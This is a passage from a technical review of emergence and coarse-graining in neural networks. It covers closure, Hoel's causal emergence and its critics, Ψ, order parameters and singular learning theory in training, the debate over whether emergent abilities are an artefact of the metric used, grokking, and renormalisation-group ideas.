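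This stricter approach still admits some strange macrostates. One example comes from a ring of cells that are each 0 or 1, where each cell's next value is the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Each 1 contributes to three cells, an odd number, so the total number of 1s always stays odd or always stays even. Whether the total is odd or even is therefore a closed macrostate that carries one bit, and its machine has two states. The conservation law is real, but the macrostate leaves out almost everything about the pattern on the ring.

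Rosas and colleagues also prove closure for a neural network. A Hopfield network is a model of memory in which $n$ neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, all influence one another. To store $m$ patterns $p^1, \dots, p^m$, its designer sets the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$ to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_\mu p_i^\mu p_j^\mu$. Define the overlap of the current activity $X$ with pattern $\mu$ as

$$Z^\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^\mu X_i,$$

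which is 1 when the activity matches the pattern exactly. The total input to neuron $j$ then works out as $\sum_\mu p_j^\mu Z^\mu$. Since each neuron's next value depends only on its input, the overlaps determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. If a thousand neurons store five patterns, five numbers predict the future of those five numbers as well as the thousand activations would.

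This is a strong example of a neural network with laws at a higher level, but the closure comes from the formula the designer used to compute the weights from the patterns. Training a language model follows no such formula, so closure has to be tested for. The test is difficult because the theory assumes a discrete process with stable statistics and because, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, the machines are hard to estimate from data for large systems.

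### Effective information and causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has proposed a way to rank levels. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, argues that a macroscopic description can carry more causal information than the complete microscopic one. He measures this by effective information. Imagine setting a system to each of its $n$ states equally often and recording where it goes next. Let $\bar P(j)$ be the average probability of ending in state $j$. The effective information is

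$$EI = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} P(j \mid i)\,\log_2 \frac{P(j \mid i)}{\bar P(j)},$$

which is the mutual information between the interventions and their effects. If each of four states leads to a different next state with certainty, $EI$ is 2 bits. If every state leads to all four at random, or if they all lead to the same one, $EI$ is zero because it makes no difference which state the experimenter chose.

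Effective information is also the product of the description's size, $\log_2 n$, and its effectiveness, which falls when transitions are noisy or when many states lead to the same next state. A coarser description always has a smaller size, but it can be so much more effective that the product rises, which Hoel calls causal emergence.

His first example has eight states. Seven of them mix evenly, so that each moves to any of the seven with probability 1/7. The eighth always stays where it is. Setting the system to all eight states equally often makes every next state equally likely, so $\bar P(j) = 1/8$. An intervention on one of the seven contributes $\log_2(8/7) \approx 0.19$ bits, and an intervention on the fixed state contributes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The average is

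$$EI_{\text{micro}} = \frac{7 \times 0.193 + 3}{8} \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}.$$

Grouping the seven mixing states into one cell leaves two macrostates, each of which leads to itself with certainty. Effective information rises to 1 bit, 0.46 bits more than in the full description.

The effect can also occur without noise. Hoel describes a deterministic network of six logic gates that each output 1 only when both their inputs are 1. Many of the network's states lead to the same next state, and grouping raises effective information from 2.43 to 3 bits. Something similar could happen in a neural network, because ReLU can give many activation patterns the same effect on the next layer.

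Causal emergence and closure are different properties. Grouping the first four-state chain into A and B gives a closed description, but effective information falls from 0.40 to 0.19 bits. The opposite happens when states 1 and 2 are grouped in a three-state chain whose transition probabilities have rows (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1). Effective information rises, but the description is not closed, because state 1 never moves directly to state 3, while state 2 does so one time in five.

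| Chain | Grouping | Closes? | Micro $EI$ (bits) | Macro $EI$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | {1, 2} and {3, 4} | Yes | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Eight states | Seven mixing states together | Yes | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Three states | {1, 2} and {3} | No | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The three-state case shows that intervening on a macrostate is ambiguous. Hoel defines such an intervention as an even average over the microstates in the cell. Setting the system to "1 or 2" then gives a 0.1 chance of moving to state 3, which is not the correct probability for either state 1 or state 2. Anyone who performs the intervention has to put the system in one of the two states, and the result will depend on which.

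### An unequal comparison

Critics of causal emergence make the more basic objection that the eight-state example uses a different experiment at each level. At the micro level, the experimenter chooses each state with probability 1/8. At the macro level, the experimenter chooses the fixed state half the time and the group of seven half the time, so each state in the group has probability 1/14.

The comparison is fair if the macroscopic weights are also applied to the microstates. The average probability of ending in the fixed state is then 1/2, and for each of the other seven it is 1/14. An intervention on one of the seven contributes $\log_2\frac{1/7}{1/14} = 1$ bit, and an intervention on the fixed state contributes $\log_2\frac{1}{1/2} = 1$ bit. The microscopic description therefore also scores 1 bit, so the macroscopic description no longer has an advantage.

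In every such example, once both levels use the same weights, coarse-graining the causes and effects can preserve or reduce mutual information but never increase it. In the eight-state chain, two macroscopic states still capture all the information that the eight microscopic states do under these weights. This makes the macroscopic description a lossless summary of the microscopic one, but it doesn't show that the macroscopic description has more causal power.

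In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) accept part of this point, and note that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised it. Overall effective information shows no causal emergence when the states are weighted by how often they naturally occur. They found gains at the macro level under every other combination of measure and weights they tried. Most of those measures are not mutual information, so the mathematical limit does not apply to them.

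*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan et al., 2023) defends effective information's even weights, arguing that a uniform distribution makes the measure reflect only the system's mechanism, whatever data the system happens to receive. This is a reasonable aim, similar to that of randomised experiments. But which distribution counts as uniform depends on how finely someone lists the states. If the mixing part of the example had 999 states instead of seven, microscopic effective information would drop from 0.54 to about 0.01 bits, while the macroscopic figure would remain at 1 bit. Listing more states that all behave identically would therefore more than double the measured causal emergence.

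The length of a time step matters too. Suppose states 1 and 2 swap places with probability 0.25 at each step, and state 3 never changes. Grouping 1 with 2 closes and gives 1 bit over any number of steps. The micro level gives 1.04 bits over one step but 0.95 bits over two, so there is causal emergence over two steps but not over one. An analyst who samples the same process half as often would reach the opposite conclusion about which level has more causal power.

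### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, revises the theory in response to such criticism. He removes the size factor and scores each level by

$$\text{determinism} + \text{specificity} - 1,$$

where determinism is high if causes have predictable effects, and specificity is high if different causes have different effects. With even weights, this score is simply $EI / \log_2 n$. In the eight-state example it is 0.18 at the micro level and 1 after grouping.

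The new version also requires consistency. Hoel places imaginary random walkers on every state of the system, follows them for five steps at both levels, and discards any coarse description whose predictions differ at all from the microscopic ones. This excludes the three-state grouping that raised effective information but was not closed. A level must therefore be closed before Hoel assesses its causal contribution. He insists that closure is not enough, because a coarse description can be perfectly consistent with the microscopic one and still contribute nothing. The grouping into A and B is an example, because it scores 0.19 while the four separate states score 0.20.

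Hoel still recommends even weights at each level, arguing that nobody judges a light switch's influence by counting its atoms. But he maintains that causal emergence no longer depends on even weights. The eight-state example supports him. With the macroscopic weights applied at both levels, the macrostates still score higher, at 1 compared with 1/3 for the microstates.

The meaning of the macroscopic description's higher score is less clear. Both levels carry 1 bit, but the score divides this by the most each description could have carried, which is 3 bits for the microscopic description and 1 bit for the macroscopic one. It is a ratio, like the efficiency that Shalizi and Moore calculated for argon. A coarser effect is generally easier to guarantee, just as the month of someone's birthday is easier to predict than the day. Setting the system to one of the seven states guarantees that it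 will still be among the seven at the next step, but not which one it will be in. This makes the macroscopic description more reliable without giving the macrostate an influence that its microstates lack.

A more attractive change is that the theory no longer has to pick a single best scale. Hoel starts from the microstates, merges them step by step, and records how much the score rises at each step. In one chain of eight states, four have identical transitions. The score rises from 0.66 to 1 as those four are merged, and further merging adds nothing. He then measures how evenly the gains are spread across the steps. Two otherwise similar systems score 1.67 and 2.07 bits on this measure, and the higher-scoring one has additional structure at intermediate scales.

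The results depend on the path, however, and most systems have many paths that merge states in different orders. Hoel suggests taking the longest consistent path to the level with the highest score, but acknowledges that the theory does not yet combine conflicting paths. The number of partitions to search also grows very quickly with the number of states. Eight states have 4,140 partitions. Twenty neurons that can each be on or off have more than a million states, which have too many partitions for anyone to examine them all. Hoel offers a shortcut that estimates the gains from the transition table directly, and he proposes applying the theory to deep networks.

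### Emergence relative to an attribute

Liu and Zhang (November 2026) accept that emergence depends on the observer and try to state exactly how. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by objects and the arrows between them. A coarse-graining maps one such structure to another, and combining two arrows before mapping them gives the same result as mapping them first and then combining them. The coarse-graining produces emergence if it meets three conditions: it belongs to a class the researcher has declared admissible, it does more than rename things, and it improves a chosen attribute, such as effective information or predictive efficiency.

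Their examples include polygons with 81 corners, which they reduce to nine corners by averaging neighbours. In one polygon, the distance from perfect rotational symmetry falls from 1.652 to 0.826, and the distance from perfect mirror symmetry also falls. In a less regular polygon, the distance from rotational symmetry rises from 7.163 to 7.843, while the distance from mirror symmetry falls from 0.531 to 0.042. Two people who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether the second polygon shows emergence. Someone who requires both symmetries to improve will find none, but someone who cares only about mirror symmetry will find it.

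On this account, closure and improvement are separate questions. Closure establishes that a macroscopic law is accurate, so it is a condition for admissibility. Liu and Zhang observe that the original theory of causal emergence maximised effective information without penalising failures of closure. Later versions also require macrostates to predict microstates to a set accuracy. This requirement addresses groupings like {1, 2} in the three-state chain, but it does not determine which weights to use when measuring effective information.

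According to Liu and Zhang, searching for the coarse-graining that most improves an attribute reduces the observer's freedom, but someone must still choose the attribute and the constraints, and several coarse-grainings may tie for best. They warn that without independent reasons for those choices, a claim of emergence may amount to saying that a preferred description does well on a preferred measure. This seems right, and it applies especially to neural networks because researchers can calculate so many different measures from the same activations.

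### Measurements in neural networks

Marrow, Michaud and Hoel adapted effective information to individual neural network layers in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020). In networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, different layers followed different trajectories during training, and redundant layers added no effective information. The measure therefore responds to what a network has learned. Identifying a macroscopic level would also require comparing the layers with coarse-grained versions of them.

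Continuous activations also make effective information harder to define. A deterministic function of continuous inputs can have infinite mutual information with them, and there is no uniform distribution over all real numbers. In *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence*, Zhang and Liu (2022) solve these problems by treating the network's output as noisy, with noise as large as its prediction error, and by restricting each input to a range from $-L$ to $L$. Both choices affect the result. For a simple invertible linear layer with little noise, doubling $L$ adds about one bit per neuron. A description with more variables therefore gains more, so the choice of $L$ can determine which level has more total effective information. Most of the activation patterns in this range may also never occur when people use the network.

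Other studies use a measure called Ψ, which does not need uniform interventions. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to a reservoir, a recurrent network whose internal connections usually stay fixed at random values. The macroscopic variable $V$ is a summary of the reservoir's activity that a model learns during training. If $Y^i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, then

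$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(Y^i_t; V_{t+1}).$$

A positive Ψ means that the summary predicts its own future better than the individual neurons do when their separate contributions are added up. In a ring of cells that starts at random, no single cell carries any information about parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The present parity completely determines the next one, so Ψ is 1 bit. The cells taken together also determine the parity, but Ψ compares the summary with the cells one at a time, so it can be positive even though the microstate contains all the information.

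Ψ can also miss cases of emergence. If two neurons are exact copies and each carries the same bit about the future of $V$, the sum counts that bit twice, so Ψ can be −1 even if $V$ predicts itself perfectly. Large networks often contain a lot of repetition, and *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* notes that Ψ can be negative in systems with many components. The paper therefore tracks changes in Ψ relative to the first round of training, which helps compare stages but cannot establish that emergence is present at any of them. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) addresses the problem of scale. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) proposes basing claims about AI systems on information decomposition, which separates the information that components share from the information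 that only their combination provides.

The most ambitious result concerns agents that learn by trial and error. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that causal emergence in the agents' internal representations aligns with their reward and predicts how much reward they eventually obtain. To test whether causal emergence merely duplicated an existing measure, the study compared it with five standard quantities, including entropy and the overall magnitude of the activations. No combination of quantity and task showed a significant correlation in more than 6 per cent of training runs, and about 5 per cent would be expected by chance at the threshold used. Causal emergence therefore appears to capture something about these agents that the five quantities do not. However, it could predict reward even if the agents' behaviour did not depend on the particular macrostates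 that the researchers chose to measure.

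## Macroscopic quantities in training and apparent sudden change

Training changes a network's weights step by step, so we can ask whether a coarse description of the weights is closed, just as we can for activations. Physicists looked for such descriptions of learning long before large language models existed, using a method from the study of magnets.

### Order parameters

In a simple model of a magnet, each of $N$ atoms has a spin of +1 or −1. The spins tend to align, while heat flips them at random. Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2014), in *A walk in the statistical mechanical formulation of neural networks*, explain how physicists replace the $N$ spins with their average $m$, the magnetisation. If every spin interacts equally with every other, the energy depends only on $m$, and in a very large magnet $m$ satisfies

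$$m = \tanh(m/T),$$

where $T$ is the temperature in suitable units. Above $T = 1$ the only solution is zero. Below it the magnet settles at one of two other values, which are ±0.53 at $T = 0.9$ and ±0.96 at $T = 0.5$. A quantity such as $m$, whose value tells one phase from another, is an order parameter. The transition is perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many spins. In a finite magnet the averages change smoothly with temperature, though an ordinary magnet has so many atoms that nobody could see the difference.

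To find order parameters for learning, physicists imagined a "teacher" network with fixed weights that labels random inputs, and a "student" network that learns from the labels. In the simplest case each network outputs a weighted sum of $N$ inputs. Let the student's weights be $w_i$ and the teacher's $v_i$, scaled so that the average of $v_i^2$ is 1, and define

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i^2.$$

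$R$ is the overlap between student and teacher, and $Q$ measures the size of the student's weights. If the inputs are independent, with zero mean and equal spread, the student's average squared error is proportional to $Q - 2R + 1$. Training in very small steps moves each weight towards the teacher's at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, so with time in suitable units

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = 1 - R, \qquad \frac{dQ}{dt} = 2(R - Q).$$

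Neither equation contains an individual weight, so $R$ and $Q$ are enough to predict the progress of a student with a million weights. But if some inputs vary more than others, the student learns the weights on the more variable inputs faster, and two students with the same $R$ and $Q$ can improve at different speeds.

In 1995 the physicists David Saad and Sara Solla derived equations of this kind for networks with a hidden layer. If student and teacher each have two hidden neurons and a thousand inputs, seven overlaps replace the student's 2,000 input weights. The error often stalls while each student neuron overlaps equally with both teacher neurons, then falls quickly once the student neurons specialise. The overlaps obey smooth equations throughout, even though the fall looks sudden.

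A language model learns from text, so there are no known teacher weights to compare it with, and its order parameters, if it has any, must be defined in some other way.

### Exact closure during training

*Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (October 2026) gives a general condition for closure that does not require a teacher. Let $\theta$ be the weights, $z = \Pi(\theta)$ the macrostate and $d\theta/dt = F(\theta)$ the training law. The macrostate follows its own law exactly when all weight settings with the same $z$ also have the same $dz/dt$. This condition is the counterpart of lumpability for a system that changes continuously.

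The paper's smallest example is a network with two weights, whose output is $u = aw$ and whose target is 2. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give an output of 1, but under training the output starts to rise at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. The output alone is therefore not closed. Adding $K = a^2 + w^2$ closes the description:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -K(u-2), \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = -4u(u-2).$$

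However, this replaces two numbers with two numbers, so closure has brought no simplification.

In the main test, a network with 240 hidden ReLU neurons and 720 parameters learns the correct outputs for three inputs. The researchers sort the neurons into three groups by which inputs activate them, and for each group they keep five averages of products of the neurons' weights. These 15 averages obey closed equations and predict the network's outputs during training to within about $10^{-13}$. A common approximation, which assumes the network's sensitivity to its weights stays at its initial value, becomes less accurate as training goes on.

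The result holds only while no neuron switches on or off for any of the three inputs, and none did during the test. When a neuron switches, it changes group, and its contribution to the old group's averages cannot be recovered from those averages. The theorem also assumes that training is continuous and uses all the examples at every moment, whereas engineers train large models in finite steps on random batches. The paper does not claim a closure of this kind for GELU and SiLU, smooth activation functions that are common in language models. It suggests that the framework may guide approximate models where exact closure is unavailable.

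The saving also depends on what the macrostate has to predict. The 15 numbers give the outputs on only three inputs. For a broad class of these networks, the paper proves that an exact smooth description of the whole function needs at least two thirds as many numbers as there are parameters, or 480 for a network of this size. The three inputs were the entire training set, so the choice was not arbitrary, but anyone who wants to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs needs a much finer macrostate.

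### Volumes of weights

Boltzmann measured a macrostate by the volume of its microstates. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, does something similar for weights. It considers all the weight settings near a solution whose loss, or average error, is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda},$$

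where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose there is one weight, $w$. If the loss is $w^2$, it stays below 0.0001 for $w$ between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval of width 0.02. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and has width 0.2.

| Loss | Width at $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ | Width at $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
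| $w^4$ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |

A weight that does not affect the loss contributes nothing to $\lambda$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, opposite changes in the two weights cancel, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 rather than 1. A low $\lambda$ means many nearby weight settings do almost equally well.

This quantity avoids a problem with Boltzmann's grid and Hoel's effective information. Measuring $w$ in units ten times smaller makes every width ten times larger but does not change the exponent. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as invariant under reparametrisation, and this invariance holds for any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse.

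The theory also offers a reason for sudden change. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to weight settings according to how well they fit $n$ examples. It assigns the most probability to the region with the lowest value of roughly $nL + \lambda \log n$, where $L$ is the region's average loss. Suppose a simple solution has $L = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 5$, and a complex one has $L = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 50$. With 10,000 examples the totals are 246 and 561, so the simple solution is more probable. With 100,000 they are 2,058 and 1,576, so the complex one is more probable, although neither solution has changed. Engineers train networks by gradient descent rather than Bayesian updating, so experiments have to establish whether real training behaves like this.

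To estimate $\lambda$, researchers sample weight settings near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked these estimates as transformers trained in two settings, and reported preliminary evidence that the estimates change along with the network's structure and behaviour. Other researchers tracked $\lambda$ for single attention heads in a two-layer transformer. Heads with the same function had similar curves, and the researchers used the curves to find a previously undescribed circuit. Barez and colleagues point out that the evidence is largely retrospective, because researchers match changes in $\lambda$ to known events after training. Nobody has yet used $\lambda$ to predict a transition.

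In a larger model the evidence is more mixed. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with 154 saved training checkpoints. They found that the standard sampling method moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. If the samples are restricted enough to prevent this, the estimate reflects only the sampler's starting assumptions. They therefore measured the loss only in the region where predictions stay the same, and compared the results with a bracket-matching circuit they had identified by intervening on the model. When a component's causal effect changed between checkpoints, the curvature of the loss around its weights tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of this was a trend shared across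 the whole model. A count of constrained directions was more specific to each component, but it did not follow the growth of circuit components that had already formed.

$\lambda$ is a mathematical fact once the network, the loss and the data are fixed, but changing the data can change it. Suppose the two-neuron layer computes its output as $c_1 a + c_2 b$, and training has set both weights to 1. Pictures of dogs facing both ways constrain both weights, so $\lambda = 1$. If every dog faces left, $b$ is always zero, so $c_2$ can take any value without affecting the loss, and $\lambda = 1/2$. $\lambda$ also depends on the choice of loss. Ji and colleagues measured how far predictions depart from the checkpoint's own, so their volumes contain networks that behave like the checkpoint, including its mistakes. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) replaces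 the loss with regret, the reward an agent misses by not acting optimally. Researchers studying one skill usually choose a loss and data other than those used in training.

### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The best-known argument about sudden change concerns models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

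In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
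| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The model improves steadily when we count its wrong tokens, but it seems to acquire the ability between the first row and the last when we count only fully correct answers. At a per-token accuracy of 0.3, the chance of a perfect answer is about six in a million, so the model would almost certainly score zero on a test with a thousand questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues found both effects in GPT-3's arithmetic. The jump disappeared when they counted wrong tokens, and larger tests showed that even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the correct option first. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image networks by choosing a suitable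 metric.

An exact-match score coarse-grains a model's outputs into right and wrong. People who need a correct sum have good reason to use it, and for them the jump in score is real. But the jump does not by itself show that something inside the model changed suddenly. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the probability of correct answers improved in small models whose accuracy was flat, although they could not predict from this when accuracy would start to rise.

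### Changes that remain under smooth metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some jumps remain under a continuous metric, which would mean that thresholds are not the whole explanation. On two multiple-choice tests, both accuracy and the probability of the correct answer began to improve only after the model's general training loss fell below a threshold. The Brier score, one of the continuous metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues had used, improved earlier, but this was misleading because a confidently wrong model can improve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, where lower is better, and a confidently wrong model scores worse than that.

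Random variation between training runs may account for other jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Someone who trained only one model of each size could easily see a jump if a run from the failing cluster at one size happened to be followed by a run from the successful cluster at the next.

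Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they retrained a small language model 80 times after resetting its final layers. Runs in one cluster failed to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while runs in the other learned to do so. The loss on the correct answers also formed clusters, but the overall training loss did not. Clustering is better evidence for a real division than a steep curve is, because stretching or compressing a scale can change how steep a curve looks but cannot move runs into the gap between two clusters.

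Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of sudden improvement. They followed Pythia models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, at different times for different seeds. The jump coincided with changes in which earlier tokens the attention heads attended to. Copying the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint before the jump recovered most of the improvement. The metric cannot explain this result, because the researchers changed the model and kept the metric the same. The jump may still have taken many steps, since most checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart.

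### Grokking and hidden progress

A sudden change in behaviour can also have a gradual internal cause. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but performs badly on new ones until much later, when its performance on them rises sharply. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The loss on new examples also drops sharply, so the jump is not just an effect of scoring answers as right or wrong.

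Barez and colleagues describe how Neel Nanda and others worked out the algorithm such a network learns, which uses trigonometric identities, and then measured its presence at earlier checkpoints. The circuit that implements the algorithm grew steadily during the long plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Performance on new examples jumped when the circuit was complete and training removed the memorised solution. This measure of progress changed smoothly, but the researchers could define it only after analysing the finished network.

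A further result suggests that the two competing mechanisms are more than a convenient description. Researchers explained grokking by a difference in how efficient the memorising and generalising circuits are when training penalises large weights. They predicted that a network that had learned to generalise would go back to memorising if trained further on a small enough dataset, and experiments confirmed this. But grokking experiments differ from language model training in the amount of data, the weight penalty and the number of passes over the data, and nobody has shown that the numerical results apply to language models.

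Conversely, a smooth average can hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. They split the change in loss on each example into contributions from different directions of movement in weight space, then grouped examples whose contributions changed at similar times. Sums that require carrying a digit made up 97 per cent of one group, compared with at most 51 per cent when examples were grouped by their total loss. In about a third of the groups, the breakthrough came after the average loss had levelled off.

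The grouping method used no labels for carrying, so the group's match with a recognisable skill is evidence that the group is real. But the researchers chose to use the directions in which the loss curved most strongly, and they regard the best choice of directions as an open question. An analyst who tried enough directions would probably find abrupt changes in some of them by chance.

Forecasters have largely accepted the point about metrics. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which continuous metrics made several standard benchmarks more than 80 per cent predictable from 0.01 per cent of the target computing power. Barez and colleagues conclude in their November 2026 review that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps. They leave open which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

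Some researchers still defend the threshold explanation. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) predicts that apparently sudden abilities will become gradual under continuous scores, and says that a discontinuity in such a score would count against this. Across models, the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found come close to such a discontinuity. Within a single training run, the test is too strict, because a finite network that learns in small enough steps changes continuously, just as a finite magnet does. A more useful test is whether an ability appears much faster than the rest of the network changes.

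## Renormalisation and the search for natural scales in networks

An order parameter describes a system at one scale, which someone has usually picked in advance. Physicists also have the renormalisation group, a procedure for moving from each scale to the next and recording how the laws change. Because of it, many physicists think some large-scale descriptions are more than a convenience, and several research groups now hope to use it on neural networks.

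### Removing every second spin

In each round of renormalisation, a physicist removes the finest variables, rewrites the interactions among those that remain, and changes the unit of length so that the thinned-out system has the same spacing as the original.

The simplest example is the Ising chain, a long row of spins with values +1 or −1 in which each spin interacts only with its two neighbours. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to $\exp(K\sum_i s_i s_{i+1})$, where the coupling $K$ is large at low temperatures. To remove the spin $s_2$ between $s_1$ and $s_3$, we add up the contributions of its two possible values:

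$$\sum_{s_2=\pm 1} e^{K s_2(s_1+s_3)} = \begin{cases} 2\cosh 2K & \text{if } s_1 = s_3, \\ 2 & \text{if } s_1 \neq s_3. \end{cases}$$

The removed spin therefore favours agreement between $s_1$ and $s_3$ by a factor of $\cosh 2K$. A direct coupling $K'$ between them would favour agreement by a factor of $e^{2K'}$. Setting the two factors equal gives

$$\tanh K' = \tanh^2 K.$$

Removing every second spin thus leaves a chain of the same kind with a weaker coupling. The table starts from $K = 1$. Its last column shows the strength of a weak magnetic field, which adds $h\sum_i s_i$ to the exponent and biases every spin towards +1. While the field is weak, each round multiplies it by $1 + \tanh 2K$.

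| Rounds | Coupling $K$ | Correlation length, in current spacings | Field $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.8 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.059 |

The correlation length is the distance over which the correlation between spins falls by a factor of about 2.7. It stays at 3.7 original sites throughout, and halves in each round only when measured in units of the spacing between surviving spins, because that spacing doubles. The surviving spins behave exactly as they did before, so the procedure loses detail without introducing error.

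### Relevance, universality and separation of scales

A fixed point is a setting that a round of renormalisation leaves unchanged. The chain has two, one at $K = 0$, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite $K$, where they all point the same way. Repeated renormalisation shrinks every finite coupling towards zero, so a one-dimensional magnet has no magnetised phase above absolute zero. A two-dimensional magnet has another fixed point, at the transition between its magnetised and unmagnetised phases.

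A variable is irrelevant if it shrinks from round to round and relevant if it grows. Suppose the couplings along a chain alternate between 0.8 and 1.35. The alternation is irrelevant, because one round produces a uniform chain with a coupling of 0.66, the same as for the chain that began with 1 throughout. The field is relevant. It grows because neighbouring spins tend to respond to it together.

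Physicists use the term universality when many different systems flow to the same fixed point. For example, near the critical point, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears, fluids obey the same power laws as certain magnets, although the two are very different microscopically. Renormalisation explains this by showing that the microscopic differences are irrelevant to large-scale behaviour near the critical point. Someone who regarded the large-scale theory as only a summary of the details would have to treat the shared power laws as a coincidence.

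How many spins we remove also makes little difference. Keeping every third spin instead of every second takes $K$ from 1 to 0.47 rather than 0.66, but the chain has the same fixed points and the correlation length is still 3.7 original sites. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, observe that many notions of scale in physics lead to the same large-scale theory. But removing spins in the same simple way is a bad choice for a two-dimensional grid, because it makes distant spins interact, and dropping these interactions by hand makes the result inexact.

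Separation of scales is a different reason to take a large-scale theory seriously. A sound wave in air may be a metre long, while a molecule travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions. Because of this gap, the equations for sound can ignore individual molecules. Universality does not require such a gap. A two-dimensional magnet at its transition is a striking example of universality, yet its patches of aligned spins occur in every size and no size stands out.

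### What could serve as scale in a network

Physicists renormalising a spin system use the spins' positions to decide which ones to remove and which to reconnect. Neurons in an ordinary layer have no such positions, since their order is arbitrary. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) says that machine learning lacks a precise notion of scale, let alone a canonical one. Researchers have proposed several substitutes.

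Depth is the most obvious candidate for a natural scale in a network, since an image classifier's early layers detect edges and its later layers detect objects. In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab related the layers of a simple generative network to rounds of renormalisation. According to Greenspan and colleagues, later work suggested that such networks do not always find the large-scale features that physicists look for.

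In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) argue that depth provides only part of the renormalisation procedure. Deeper layers discard detail, but the procedure also needs a counterpart to rescaling, and they propose that this is broader training data. Their model describes each item by on/off features, ordered from coarse to fine. Each round adds a new coarse feature that is on half the time, adjusts the probabilities to keep the total information constant, and drops the finest feature. For a given amount of information, repeated rounds lead to a unique fixed point, in which the probability of a pattern depends only on the finest feature that is on.

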